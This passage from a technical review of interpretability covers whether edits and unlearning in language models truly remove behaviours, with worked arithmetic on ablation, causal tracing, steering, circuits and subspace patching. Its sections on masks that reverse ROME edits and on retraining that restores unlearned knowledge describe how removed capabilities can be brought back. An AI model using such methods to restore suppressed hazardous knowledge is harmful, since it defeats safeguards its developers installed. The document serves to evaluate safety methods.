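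The results are stronger evidence against an abrupt switch than for a fixed opposition. The extra doses lay between the fitted ones, and a curve through the same three points predicted them more accurately than the straight line did. A backup head that does steadily more as the signal fades would also have a negative slope, even if it had never opposed the right answer. Gemma's neuron is better evidence of a fixed opposition because it measurably worked against the verdict before any intervention. These results all come from one true-or-false task and one small circuit, and the way components were selected probably affected the share of counterweights.

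*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that opposition is common in normal runs. In five of seven model families, what each layer added to the residual stream tended to partly oppose what the previous layer had added. The average cosine was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and weakening the output reduced the opposition almost in proportion. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so any opposition in its normal runs has to come from particular heads.

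### What a deletion leaves behind

Deleting a component has different consequences under the two accounts. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of a biased answer, and a later component is either a counterweight or a backup.

| Later component | Its effect before | Total bias before | Its effect after deletion | Total bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

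Deleting the head lowers the bias by 0.6 in both networks, far less than the 2 that the head contributed. In the network with the counterweight, no bias remains, and the drop was small only because there was little bias to remove. In the network with the backup, 70 per cent of the bias survives. Since the drop is the same in both, the editor can distinguish them by measuring the remaining bias or by a second ablation. Removing the later component as well would bring the bias in the network with the backup to zero.

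The value that replaces the deleted activation also matters. If a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, m is 3, and setting the activation to zero is a dose of −3. The editor meant to remove the signal but has pushed it well past the value for the opposite answer, where a counterweight may start to promote the behaviour it used to oppose. Replacing the activation with an average avoids this on most inputs, but not all. For one of GPT-2's name movers, Ahmad and colleagues found that the average fell outside the range between the two natural values for 40 per cent of prompt pairs. An editor who permanently deletes a head gives every input a different dose, and should look for inputs on which the fault has become worse.

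Opposition also affects edits that add something. If the next layer cancels part of what a steering edit adds to the stream, the edit has to be strong to have any effect. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering has sometimes needed up to ten times a feature's highest normal strength, but they did not test it.

### One mask for many edits

Compensation happens every time the model runs, so a good behavioural test will detect its effect. But such a test can miss a mechanism that stays inactive until someone changes the weights, as Holmov and colleagues did with a mask that reversed ROME and MEMIT edits it had not been trained on.

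They trained each mask on edits to ten types of fact, such as a person's native language, and counted an edit as reversed if the old answer became more probable than the new one. The masks reversed between 82 and 90 per cent of the edits they were trained on, depending on the model and method. For ROME, they reversed 82 per cent of unseen edits of the same types in GPT-2 XL and 79 per cent in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. On edits to ten other types of fact, those rates fell to 77 and 59 per cent.

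This measure is lenient because the model only has to choose between two answers. A model that had never learned what Marie Curie discovered might still prefer radium to krypton about half the time once nothing pushed it towards krypton. The 59 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the Llama model had kept those facts. A stricter measure is how often the model's top prediction matched that of the unedited model, which happened for 60 to 78 per cent of unseen edits to familiar types of fact. Even a match doesn't always indicate a remembered fact, because the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the old answer an average probability of only 4.5 per cent, so its top prediction must often have been something else.

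Holmov and colleagues did not apply the same edits and mask to a model that had never held the facts, a control that could have separated memory from guessing. If radium had won as often in that model, the mask would only have been removing the edit. Many of the old facts probably survived anyway, since ROME changes only one matrix.

The result also has a benign use. Some ROME edits leave a model unable to produce sensible text, and the mask repaired much of this damage. For the most damaging edit, it lowered perplexity from about 22 million to 55. The owner of a maliciously edited model might also benefit from the original facts still being there.

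### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Researchers who study unlearning have developed a more general recovery test. It has to involve more than retraining the model on what it was meant to forget and checking whether it answers correctly again, because retraining on a fact teaches that fact whether or not any trace of it was left.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by dividing the removed facts into two groups, retraining the model on one and testing it on the other. They chose facts that couldn't be inferred from each other. If a model has unlearned 100 unrelated dates and retraining on 80 of them brings back the other 20, those 20 must still have been in the weights, because the retraining can't have supplied them. With the unlearning methods of the time, this procedure recovered 88 per cent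 of the models' original accuracy.

Testing on separate facts does not remove every confusion. Retraining also teaches the format of the questions, the kind of answer they call for and the habit of answering at all, and each of these can raise the score of a model that knows nothing about the subject. The right comparison is a model that never held the knowledge and then went through the same retraining. A tester can express the result as

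R = (A_edited − A_control) / (A_original − A_control)

where each A is accuracy on the untaught facts after retraining. Suppose that the original model scores 80 per cent, the edited model 65 and the control 50. R is then 15/30, so half of the knowledge was still recoverable. If the tester had assumed that an ignorant model would score 25 per cent, the level of guessing among four options, R would have come out at 40/55, or 73 per cent.

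Building such a control for a large model takes a lot of compute, because it means training from scratch without the relevant text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, training models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material about biological threats. These models withstood far more retraining than models that had learned the material and then gone through existing unlearning methods. An option that takes less compute is to invent facts and train only one of two copies of a model on them. Deeb and Roger warn that this can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is, because facts added in a short final round of training may be easier to remove than facts learned during the original training.

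A model can give the same answers as one that never learned the unwanted material and still contain the old mechanism. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate the outputs of a model that had never seen the unwanted material, but a little fine-tuning brought the old ability back. When they instead trained a new network with random starting weights on the outputs of a model that had unlearned something, the new network learned the behaviour without the hidden ability.

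A high R is strong evidence that an edit left the knowledge in place, but a low R is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a different kind of retraining might have recovered more. Testers can make a low R more convincing by trying several retraining methods and reporting how much training each one used. The amount of training matters because an edited model that relearns much faster than the control has probably kept some of the knowledge, even if both end up with the same score.

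### Information that a probe can read

A quicker way to look for remnants of the old mechanism is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a piece of information from the model's activations. Gonen and Goldberg used one to recover gender from debiased word vectors. If a probe can still recover the Space Needle's location as Seattle from an edited model's activations, some trace of the old fact may remain.

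A probe needs the same control as retraining, which is a model that never knew where the tower stood. The probe is trained on its own examples, so it may learn general clues, such as a name that sounds American, and do nearly as well on the control as on the edited model. Only the difference in the probe's accuracy between the two models is evidence about the edit.

Even a real trace may have no influence on what the model does. Ahmad and colleagues found neurons whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", but which had no effect on the model's verdict or worked against it. The results of Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a probe could also mislead. The next layer almost completely cancels some of what a layer writes, so a probe placed between the two could read this information perfectly even though hardly any of it gets further.

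To find out whether the model uses the information the probe reads, a tester has to change that information and watch the output. If removing it from the edited model makes "Seattle" less likely under misleading prompts, the trace was contributing to those failures. If nothing changes, the model may not be using the trace. A probe can also miss a trace that is present. Samanta and colleagues used flexible classifiers to detect traces that a linear one had missed.

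### When nobody can retrain the model

A developer may reply that much of this doesn't matter in practice. Many companies keep their models' weights private and let customers send only text, so customers can't retrain the model or mask its weights to bring back an old mechanism. If the edited model behaves well on everything customers might send, it may be good enough for that service, even if a researcher with full access could restore the fault in an afternoon.

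This reply is reasonable, within limits. For example, Lee and colleagues had to change weights directly to bring back GPT-2 medium's toxicity. Demanding complete removal could also lead an editor to make a more drastic edit with worse side effects, as in Samanta and colleagues' autoencoder.

The reply does not cover mechanisms that a customer can reactivate with a prompt. After a fact is edited, a misleading passage in the prompt sometimes brings back the old answer without any change to the weights. The reply also does not cover compensation by backup attention heads, which requires no further intervention.

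It also depends on the weights staying private and unchanged. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it, and the results of Deeb and Roger apply directly. The company may also retrain the model itself, as developers routinely do to adapt their models to new tasks. Even training unrelated to the old fault could strengthen whatever the edit left behind. A developer who relies on a mask should therefore record that the edit is a mask and repeat the original tests after every update.

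## Does a successful edit show that the right part of the model was edited?

A developer who wants a repair and not a mask has to change the computation that produces the fault. Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found that computation. For example, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that capabilities can be localized to attention heads, and that ablating those heads removes or alters the capability. The reasoning behind such claims usually runs like this:

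1. A probe, a patching experiment or some other clue suggests that part X of the model causes the behaviour.
2. Editing X changes the behaviour as expected.
3. Editing X would not have had this effect unless X caused the behaviour.
4. So X causes the behaviour.

The third premise usually goes unstated, and editing X alone can't test it. It fails in the scoring example, where edit C's cap corrected the tested score without changing the source of the bias. To test the premise in a real network, researchers have to edit parts they don't suspect and see whether those edits fail to correct the fault.

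### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

Meng and colleagues decided where to apply ROME with the help of causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The experimenter first runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which one model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, the numbers that represent those tokens at the start, cut this to 0.001. The experimenter then repeats the noisy run but restores the original state at one token and one layer, or a few neighbouring layers. The size of the recovery measures how much that state contributes:

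effect = (P_restored − P_noisy) / (P_original − P_noisy)

If restoring a state brought the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461/0.922, or one half.

Averaged over many facts, tracing effects pointed to early and middle MLP layers, and ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J produced correctly, one by one, and found that many seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. If tracing finds the right place to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work best on the facts that tracing places there.

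They applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers, one at a time. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the correlation between success and the tracing effect was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace there were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

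These figures need some care, because ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left tracing little variation to predict within any of those layers. The high scores are stronger evidence against the third premise, since edits succeeded at almost every layer tested, including those where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

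But a lack of variation can't explain all of the results. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and set other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, leaving plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing helped most with fine-tuning when the goal was to make the model give the right answer from the same noisy subject that tracing uses. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better than following the trace.

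An edit at layer 6 might succeed because it writes a signal for "Paris" strong enough to outweigh whatever layers 16 to 20 add for "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. They find this puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers usually breaks the model. The edit might also work by activating a dormant direction, one that doesn't normally influence the output.

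Causal tracing may still correctly show where information travels during a run. It helped show that the subject's last token matters, and ROME works better at that token than at others. Hase and colleagues argue that finding where a model carries a fact and finding the best place to change it are separate problems. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts and two models of up to six billion parameters.

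### Random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the third premise on a broader behaviour, truthfulness. They started from inference-time intervention, an existing steering method that had made Alpaca-7B more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

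The method trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish truthful answers from false ones, and keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. At each of these heads it takes the direction u from the average output on false answers to the average on truthful ones. While the model writes, it adds

ασu

to the head's output, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along u and α is a strength that the experimenter sets. Wang and Veitch had language models judge the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, then multiplied the two scores. A model that declined every question would otherwise look perfectly truthful.

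As a control, they steered 16 random sets of 16 heads in the same way. Steering the chosen heads worked far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This looks like strong evidence that truthfulness depends on the chosen heads.

But the comparison is flawed because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the directions. If a head's output barely differs between truthful and false answers, the estimated direction u will be mostly noise, and steering that head may fail even if a better direction would have worked.

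Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit they could find at each location. They trained on pairs of truthful and false answers, raising the probability of the truthful one relative to the false one. The edit adds this term to the residual stream at each layer:

(a·o)Wb

Here o lists the outputs of all the layer's heads, W is the matrix that writes those outputs to the stream, and the vectors a and b are learned during training. The vector b determines what the edit adds, and a·o determines how strongly the edit adds it on the current input. Setting b to zero everywhere except at selected heads confines the added signal to those heads.

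The trained edit gave a nearly perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness when all heads were available, far better than the original steering. It did about as well when confined to the 16 chosen heads, but it often did just as well when confined to the same random sets of heads that had failed under simple steering.

Editing sixteen heads might let an optimizer produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch repeated the search with one head at a time. Of 24 heads drawn at random, five matched the edit that used every head, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work equally well, though with so few draws the number could plausibly be from about 70 to 430.

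A weak edit can make a location look special. Suppose attention heads A and B can both write a direction t that makes the model more truthful. A simple method's estimate of t has a cosine of 0.8 with t at head A and 0.1 at head B, so steering with equal strength moves the residual stream eight times as far along t at A. An optimizer that finds t at both heads removes this difference, so the first comparison measured only how well the simple method estimates t at each head.

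The trained edits are less local than they look, because only b is confined to the selected heads, while a can take input from every head in the same layer. An edit to a random head may therefore pass on information from other heads in that layer. Training can also create a new way for the model to produce truthful answers, so its success shows that a head can control the behaviour, but not that it does so in the unedited model.

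The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers and don't depend on what the model writes. Wang and Veitch think these heads may have a special role in what the model "knows", but they don't regard the scores as rigorous evidence of it. Their experiment shows that the third premise can fail after an apparently convincing control, but it covers only one model and one behaviour, so it can't show how often the premise fails.

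### Several circuits for one behaviour

The inference also assumes that the behaviour has a single location. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network can do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for each of the two allowed combinations.

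Researchers ran every possible sub-network, or circuit, by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. When they interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, more than 45,000 in total. Searching the network for a given algorithm was no more conclusive. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

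As the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network then has less spare capacity.

These counts show that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly without being the only description that fits. They do not mean that the XOR network contains 85 independent copies of the computation, because the circuits overlap and Méloux and colleagues tested each one with the rest of the network removed. Language models differ greatly from these toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the problem is equally severe there.

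A related study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), tested five Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task. The model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word. The researchers varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits from the five models by deleting connections that hardly affected the output.

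Each circuit outperformed 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and removing any one circuit reduced accuracy to almost zero. But the circuits differed, and in the largest model, two circuits found using words of different frequency shared only about 37 per cent of their combined connections. Someone could easily conclude from this that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

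To check, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all the conditions and added those found in only one condition's circuit. In the largest model, connections found with only one kind of word improved copying of the other kinds 97 per cent as much as they improved copying of that kind, compared with 81 per cent in the smallest model. The differences between circuits therefore mostly came from how the search selected connections. The same procedure did detect different mechanisms in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, but it could still have missed specialization in particular features inside a component.

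Someone who extracts a single circuit from one set of prompts could end up editing connections that are missing from another, equally good circuit. Connections that recur across different kinds of input are safer targets. In every Pythia model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

### Parts that every task needs

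Ablating a part can also do more damage than ablating a random control because the model depends on that part for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. They ablated each circuit and, for comparison, a random set with the same size and mix of heads and MLPs. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage.

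They then ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. The circuits shared many MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLPs.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points. But the neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit, compared with 88.6 per cent for whole components. An editor choosing between neurons and whole components would have to accept either incomplete coverage of the target task or side effects on other tasks. Preliminary results with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B were similar to those for neurons.

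Li and Subramani ranked model components with two methods. The circuits the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The components an editor selects can therefore depend more on the ranking method than on the behaviour the editor is trying to locate.

### Evidence that location matters

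Hase and colleagues and Wang and Veitch measured changes in behaviour, which an edit that hides a fault can produce as well as one that fixes its cause. Their results therefore don't show that an editor may as well choose a location at random. The choice of location may matter more for whether the old behaviour returns.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this on facts in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. They distinguish two stages in recalling a fact. When a model reads an athlete's name, certain MLPs look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing measure effects on the final answer, so Guo and colleagues expected them to favour the components that do the extraction. Blocking extraction leaves the sport in the stream, where another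 kind of question might still retrieve it.

To find where the model looks up facts about athletes, the researchers trained probes on different layers and chose the MLPs where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For the more varied facts in CounterFact, they identified the components that directly affected the answer, then chose the MLPs that fed those components. They fine-tuned only the selected MLPs, training the model to give new answers while preserving other facts and ordinary text prediction. For comparison, they also edited parts chosen by causal tracing or a faster approximation of it, random components, random MLPs, all MLPs, and the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random edits each changed the same number of parameters.

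Edits to the lookup stage remained more effective when the question was changed to multiple-choice. They were also more resistant to relearning in a split test like Deeb and Roger's, which retrains the model on half of the edited facts and tests it on the other half. Edits guided by the tracing methods often did as well as or worse than training the whole model, which agrees with the doubts Hase and colleagues raised.

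Lookup edits might have succeeded merely because they avoided attention heads, but Guo and colleagues report the same conclusions with the random-MLP control included. They also found that probes recovered less of the old information after lookup edits. This is weaker support for athletes, because probes had guided the choice of layers. Multiple-choice questions and relearning do not have this problem.

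The advantage may be limited to factual knowledge. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found no comparable benefit over random components in tests of further training. It suggests that circuits made mostly of MLPs, which often handle facts, stay in place during training, while those made mostly of attention heads move. If so, circuit locations identified before training would become outdated sooner for skills than for facts.

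Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers can't directly check whether an edit changed the right weights. Checking against another localization method would only show whether the two methods agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance where the information would go. They trained models with one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only a randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. Training on ordinary text could change all the weights.

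Existing unlearning methods suppressed the details in the models' answers, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues applied a simple gradient-based method to the weights that actually stored the details, it erased the details and withstood the attacks. This is the clearest evidence so far that editing the right weights can make removal harder to reverse.

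This evidence comes from an unusually favourable case. The details to forget and the details to keep were in separate weights, so an editor could erase one set with less risk to the other. A naturally trained model may not separate them this way, and its editor has no record of which weights hold which details.

### Which comparisons support a claim about location?

"The behaviour is located here" can mean several things, each of which needs a different comparison:

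| Claim | Comparison | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| An edit here can control the behaviour | The edited model and the original | The behaviour changes |
| This is a better place to edit than others | Equally well-optimized edits at random places of the same size and type | The chosen place does better |
| The unedited model relies on this part | Ablation of random parts of the same size and type | Ablating the chosen part does more damage |
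| This part serves the behaviour in particular | Ablation of parts chosen for other tasks, and tests on those tasks | The damage falls mainly on the behaviour in question |
| Editing here removes the mechanism | Edits elsewhere that change the behaviour equally, followed by the same recovery test | Less of the behaviour returns |

Ablation can understate a part's importance if other parts compensate, so a small effect does not rule the part out. The number of random places used for comparison also matters, because a chosen place that is no better than the rest still has a one in twenty chance of beating all 19 random ones.

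Suppose an editor suspects that eight attention heads cause a model's biased answers. Training an edit to those heads lowers the rate of biased answers from 20 to 5 per cent, but equally careful edits to 19 random sets of eight heads do the same, so the drop alone is no evidence that the suspected heads are special. The editor then gives every edited model the same further training on unrelated text. If the rate returns to between 14 and 18 per cent in the models edited at random heads, but only to 6 per cent in the model edited at the suspected heads, those heads probably contain more of the mechanism behind the bias than the random sets do.

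## How can an intervention succeed through a route the model does not normally use?

An intervention can control a behaviour through a part of the model that seems to have no role in it. For example, ROME can insert a fact at almost any layer of GPT-J, and edits to random attention heads can make Alpaca-7B more truthful. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way this can happen. An intervention can use information that later layers normally ignore to activate a normally inactive part of the network. The output then changes as it would if the intervention had acted on the model's own mechanism.

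### Patching along one direction

Most of the patching experiments described so far copied the whole activation of a component. Subspace patching copies only part of it, along one or a few directions. Let h be a component's activations on one prompt, h′ its activations on another, and v a direction of length 1. Patching from the second prompt into the first gives

h_patched = h + (h′·v − h·v)v

The product h·v is the position of h along v. The patch moves h along v until its position matches that of h′, and leaves the part of h at right angles to v unchanged. Researchers change only this direction because a component usually represents many features at once, and copying all of h′ would change them all.

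A patch along v can change the output only if the two prompts differ along v and a push along v can affect the output. A direction that meets both conditions looks as if it carries the signal. But Makelov and colleagues point out that it may be a mixture of two other directions, each of which meets only one of them:

- A disconnected direction can take any value without changing the output. It may differ greatly between prompts, but nothing later in the network responds to it.
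- A dormant direction, as before, can change the output when pushed but hardly varies between ordinary prompts.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues show the effect in a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output. The input weights are (1, 0, 1), so the hidden state is (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is

0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

and the network copies its input. Unit 1 is disconnected, because it holds x but has an output weight of 0. Unit 2 is dormant, because it is always 0 but has an output weight of 2. Only unit 3 carries the signal.

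Suppose x = 1 and we patch from a run with x′ = 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their positions along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2. Multiplying this difference by the direction gives (2, 2, 0). Adding that to the original state gives the patched state (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

| What the patch copies | Hidden state | Output |
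|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch produces the same output as copying unit 3. But unit 3 still holds 1, and the other 4 in the output comes through unit 2, which is zero on every input the network can receive. Copying units 1 and 2 in full has no effect, even though the patched direction lies entirely within them. The patch works only because its direction combines the two units, so the difference in unit 1 changes the value of unit 2.

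The output is exactly 5 because unit 2 has an output weight of 2. With a weight of 3 it would be 7, although the unpatched network would still copy its input perfectly, so the strength of such a patch can't be predicted from the network's normal behaviour. It also depends on how the direction mixes the two units. If the direction makes an angle α with unit 1, the patch moves unit 2 by 4 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, where the direction weights both units equally.

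Transformer MLPs have many directions that could form such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden activations, and its down-projection reduces them to the 768 numbers of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. If one attention head writes a feature to the stream and a later head reads it, an MLP between them also receives the feature. Its hidden activations will probably vary with the feature, including along directions that don't affect its output. Some other hidden direction will write exactly what the later head reads, because the down-projection can produce any output. A mixture of the two directions could control the feature even if the MLP normally plays no part. Makelov and colleagues expect most MLPs between two such heads to contain such a mixture.

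### Predicting a name in GPT-2 small

Gradient descent can find the mixture automatically. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses it to search for directions. The experimenter takes pairs of prompts that differ in one feature, patches along a trial direction, and adjusts the direction until the output changes as it would if the feature had changed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a form of activation patching in a transformed basis, which means that it rotates the activations and then copies some of the new coordinates. Training depends only on the output, so it can select a mixture as readily as the direction the model uses.

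Makelov and colleagues tested this on the task where earlier researchers found the backup name movers. In "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the next word should be "Mary". According to that earlier work, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. This signal determines which name the name movers in later layers copy. If a patch reverses the signal, the model should answer "John".

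The researchers therefore patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names in the first sentence. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. Both locations lie between the heads that write the signal and most of the heads that read it, but the earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that had not appeared in training.

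They measured the fractional decrease in logit difference,

F = 1 − D_patched / D_original

where D is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. F is zero if the patch changes nothing, 100 per cent if it makes the two names equally likely, and higher still if the repeated name comes out ahead. A negative F means that the patch helped the right name. Without a patch, D averages about 3.5, which makes the right name roughly 33 times as probable as the other.

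| What the patch copies | Decrease in logit difference (%) | Model predicts the repeated name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0 | 0.0 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
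| Its disconnected part alone | 13.9 | 0.4 |

Copying the whole MLP slightly increased GPT-2's confidence in the right name, but copying one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that the down-projection maps to zero, even though copying that part alone had no effect. That part and the rest of the direction had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal lengths that the three-unit network suggests.

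The residual-stream direction lost little of its effect in the same test. "Disconnected" has a looser meaning here, because every direction in the stream can influence some later component. Makelov and colleagues removed the part that does not affect where three name movers attend. That part can still influence other components, which explains why it had a small effect by itself.

Other evidence separates the two directions. The residual-stream direction had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. On this task, only the four heads known to write the position signal wrote different amounts along the residual-stream direction for the two name orders. The MLP's output normally varied little with name order, but after the patch it varied strongly, in the opposite direction.

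The most informative control used an MLP with random weights, scaled to give outputs of the usual size. The researchers left the real MLP in place and added to its output only the change that a patch produced in the random MLP. DAS found a direction in the random MLP that reduced the logit difference even more than the direction from the real MLP had. The random MLP has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction in the real MLP is not evidence that the real MLP has learned anything about them.

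The MLP may represent name order in a larger subspace, which a single direction captures badly. With 100 directions in the MLP, the decrease rose to 62 per cent, but it fell to 17 per cent when the researchers split each direction into its ignored part and the remainder and copied the two independently. The same split had little effect on 100 directions in the residual stream, where the decrease was 190 per cent before and 200 per cent after.

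### The link to rank-one edits

A patch lasts for one run, but Makelov and colleagues prove that any patch along one direction of an MLP's hidden activations has a permanent counterpart. It is a rank-one edit to the down-projection W, the kind of change that ROME makes:

W′ = W + abᵀ, where a = (h′·v − h·v)Wv and b·h = 1

For the activations h, this adds the vector a to the MLP's output, just as the patch does. Many vectors b satisfy the condition, including the one in ROME's full formula.

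In the three-unit network, W is (0, 2, 1) and a is 4. If b is (1, 0, 0), the edited weights are (4, 2, 1), and an input of 1 gives an output of 5. The edit has connected unit 1, which previously had no effect on the output, and left the weight on unit 3 unchanged.

A fact edit needs the same two things as the misleading patch: the vector b must respond to the subject, and a must push later layers towards the new answer. W need not have stored the old fact, because after a ROME edit the matrix returns the new value for the key whatever W contained before. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME works in layers where tracing shows little sign of the fact.

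Makelov and colleagues checked the link on GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts that the model knew. For each pair, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained a direction in an MLP to transfer the answer from one prompt to the other. Patching along this direction often succeeded, but the effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and copying the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. Replacing the patches with the matching rank-one edits gave almost the same results, even though an edit acts on every token and a patch on only one.

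They also did the reverse, starting from ROME edits and looking for an activation intervention with the same effect. Their intervention subtracts an activation's component along v, but allows v to have any length. In layers 20 to 35, it closely matched ROME. Without the part of v that the down-projection maps to zero, it produced less than a thousandth of the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability. The hidden direction that writes the new answer evidently varied too little by itself, so the intervention had to be triggered by activity that the original matrix maps to zero.

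Makelov and colleagues don't count this as a flaw in ROME, because an edit is supposed to change the model and may open a new route to do so. But the edit's success doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact. They also note that they compared the interventions only by the new answer's probability and the overall disturbance to the layer, and did not test related facts.

### The case against calling it an illusion

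In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, agree that such directions exist and will be common. They object to the word "illusion" and to the test that Makelov and colleagues use to detect one.

They mainly argue that a genuine representation can include directions that later layers ignore. Earlier layers determine how activations vary between inputs, later layers determine which of this variation affects the output, and nothing in training makes the two match. In the three-unit network, every hidden state lies along (1, 0, 1), so half of the variation is in a unit that the output ignores. A direction that tracks a feature will often have an ignored part. Removing that part may weaken a patch, but this doesn't show that the direction fails to represent the feature.

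Wu and colleagues apply the test to unit 3, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the faithful direction. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so unit 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that the output does not depend on, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The faithful direction therefore keeps 20 per cent of its effect, less than the 29 per cent that the MLP direction kept in GPT-2.

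The 20 per cent figure depends on the remainder's length, which is about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to that length gives (0, 2, 1)/√5. The patched state is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again, so unit 3 passes. Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result.

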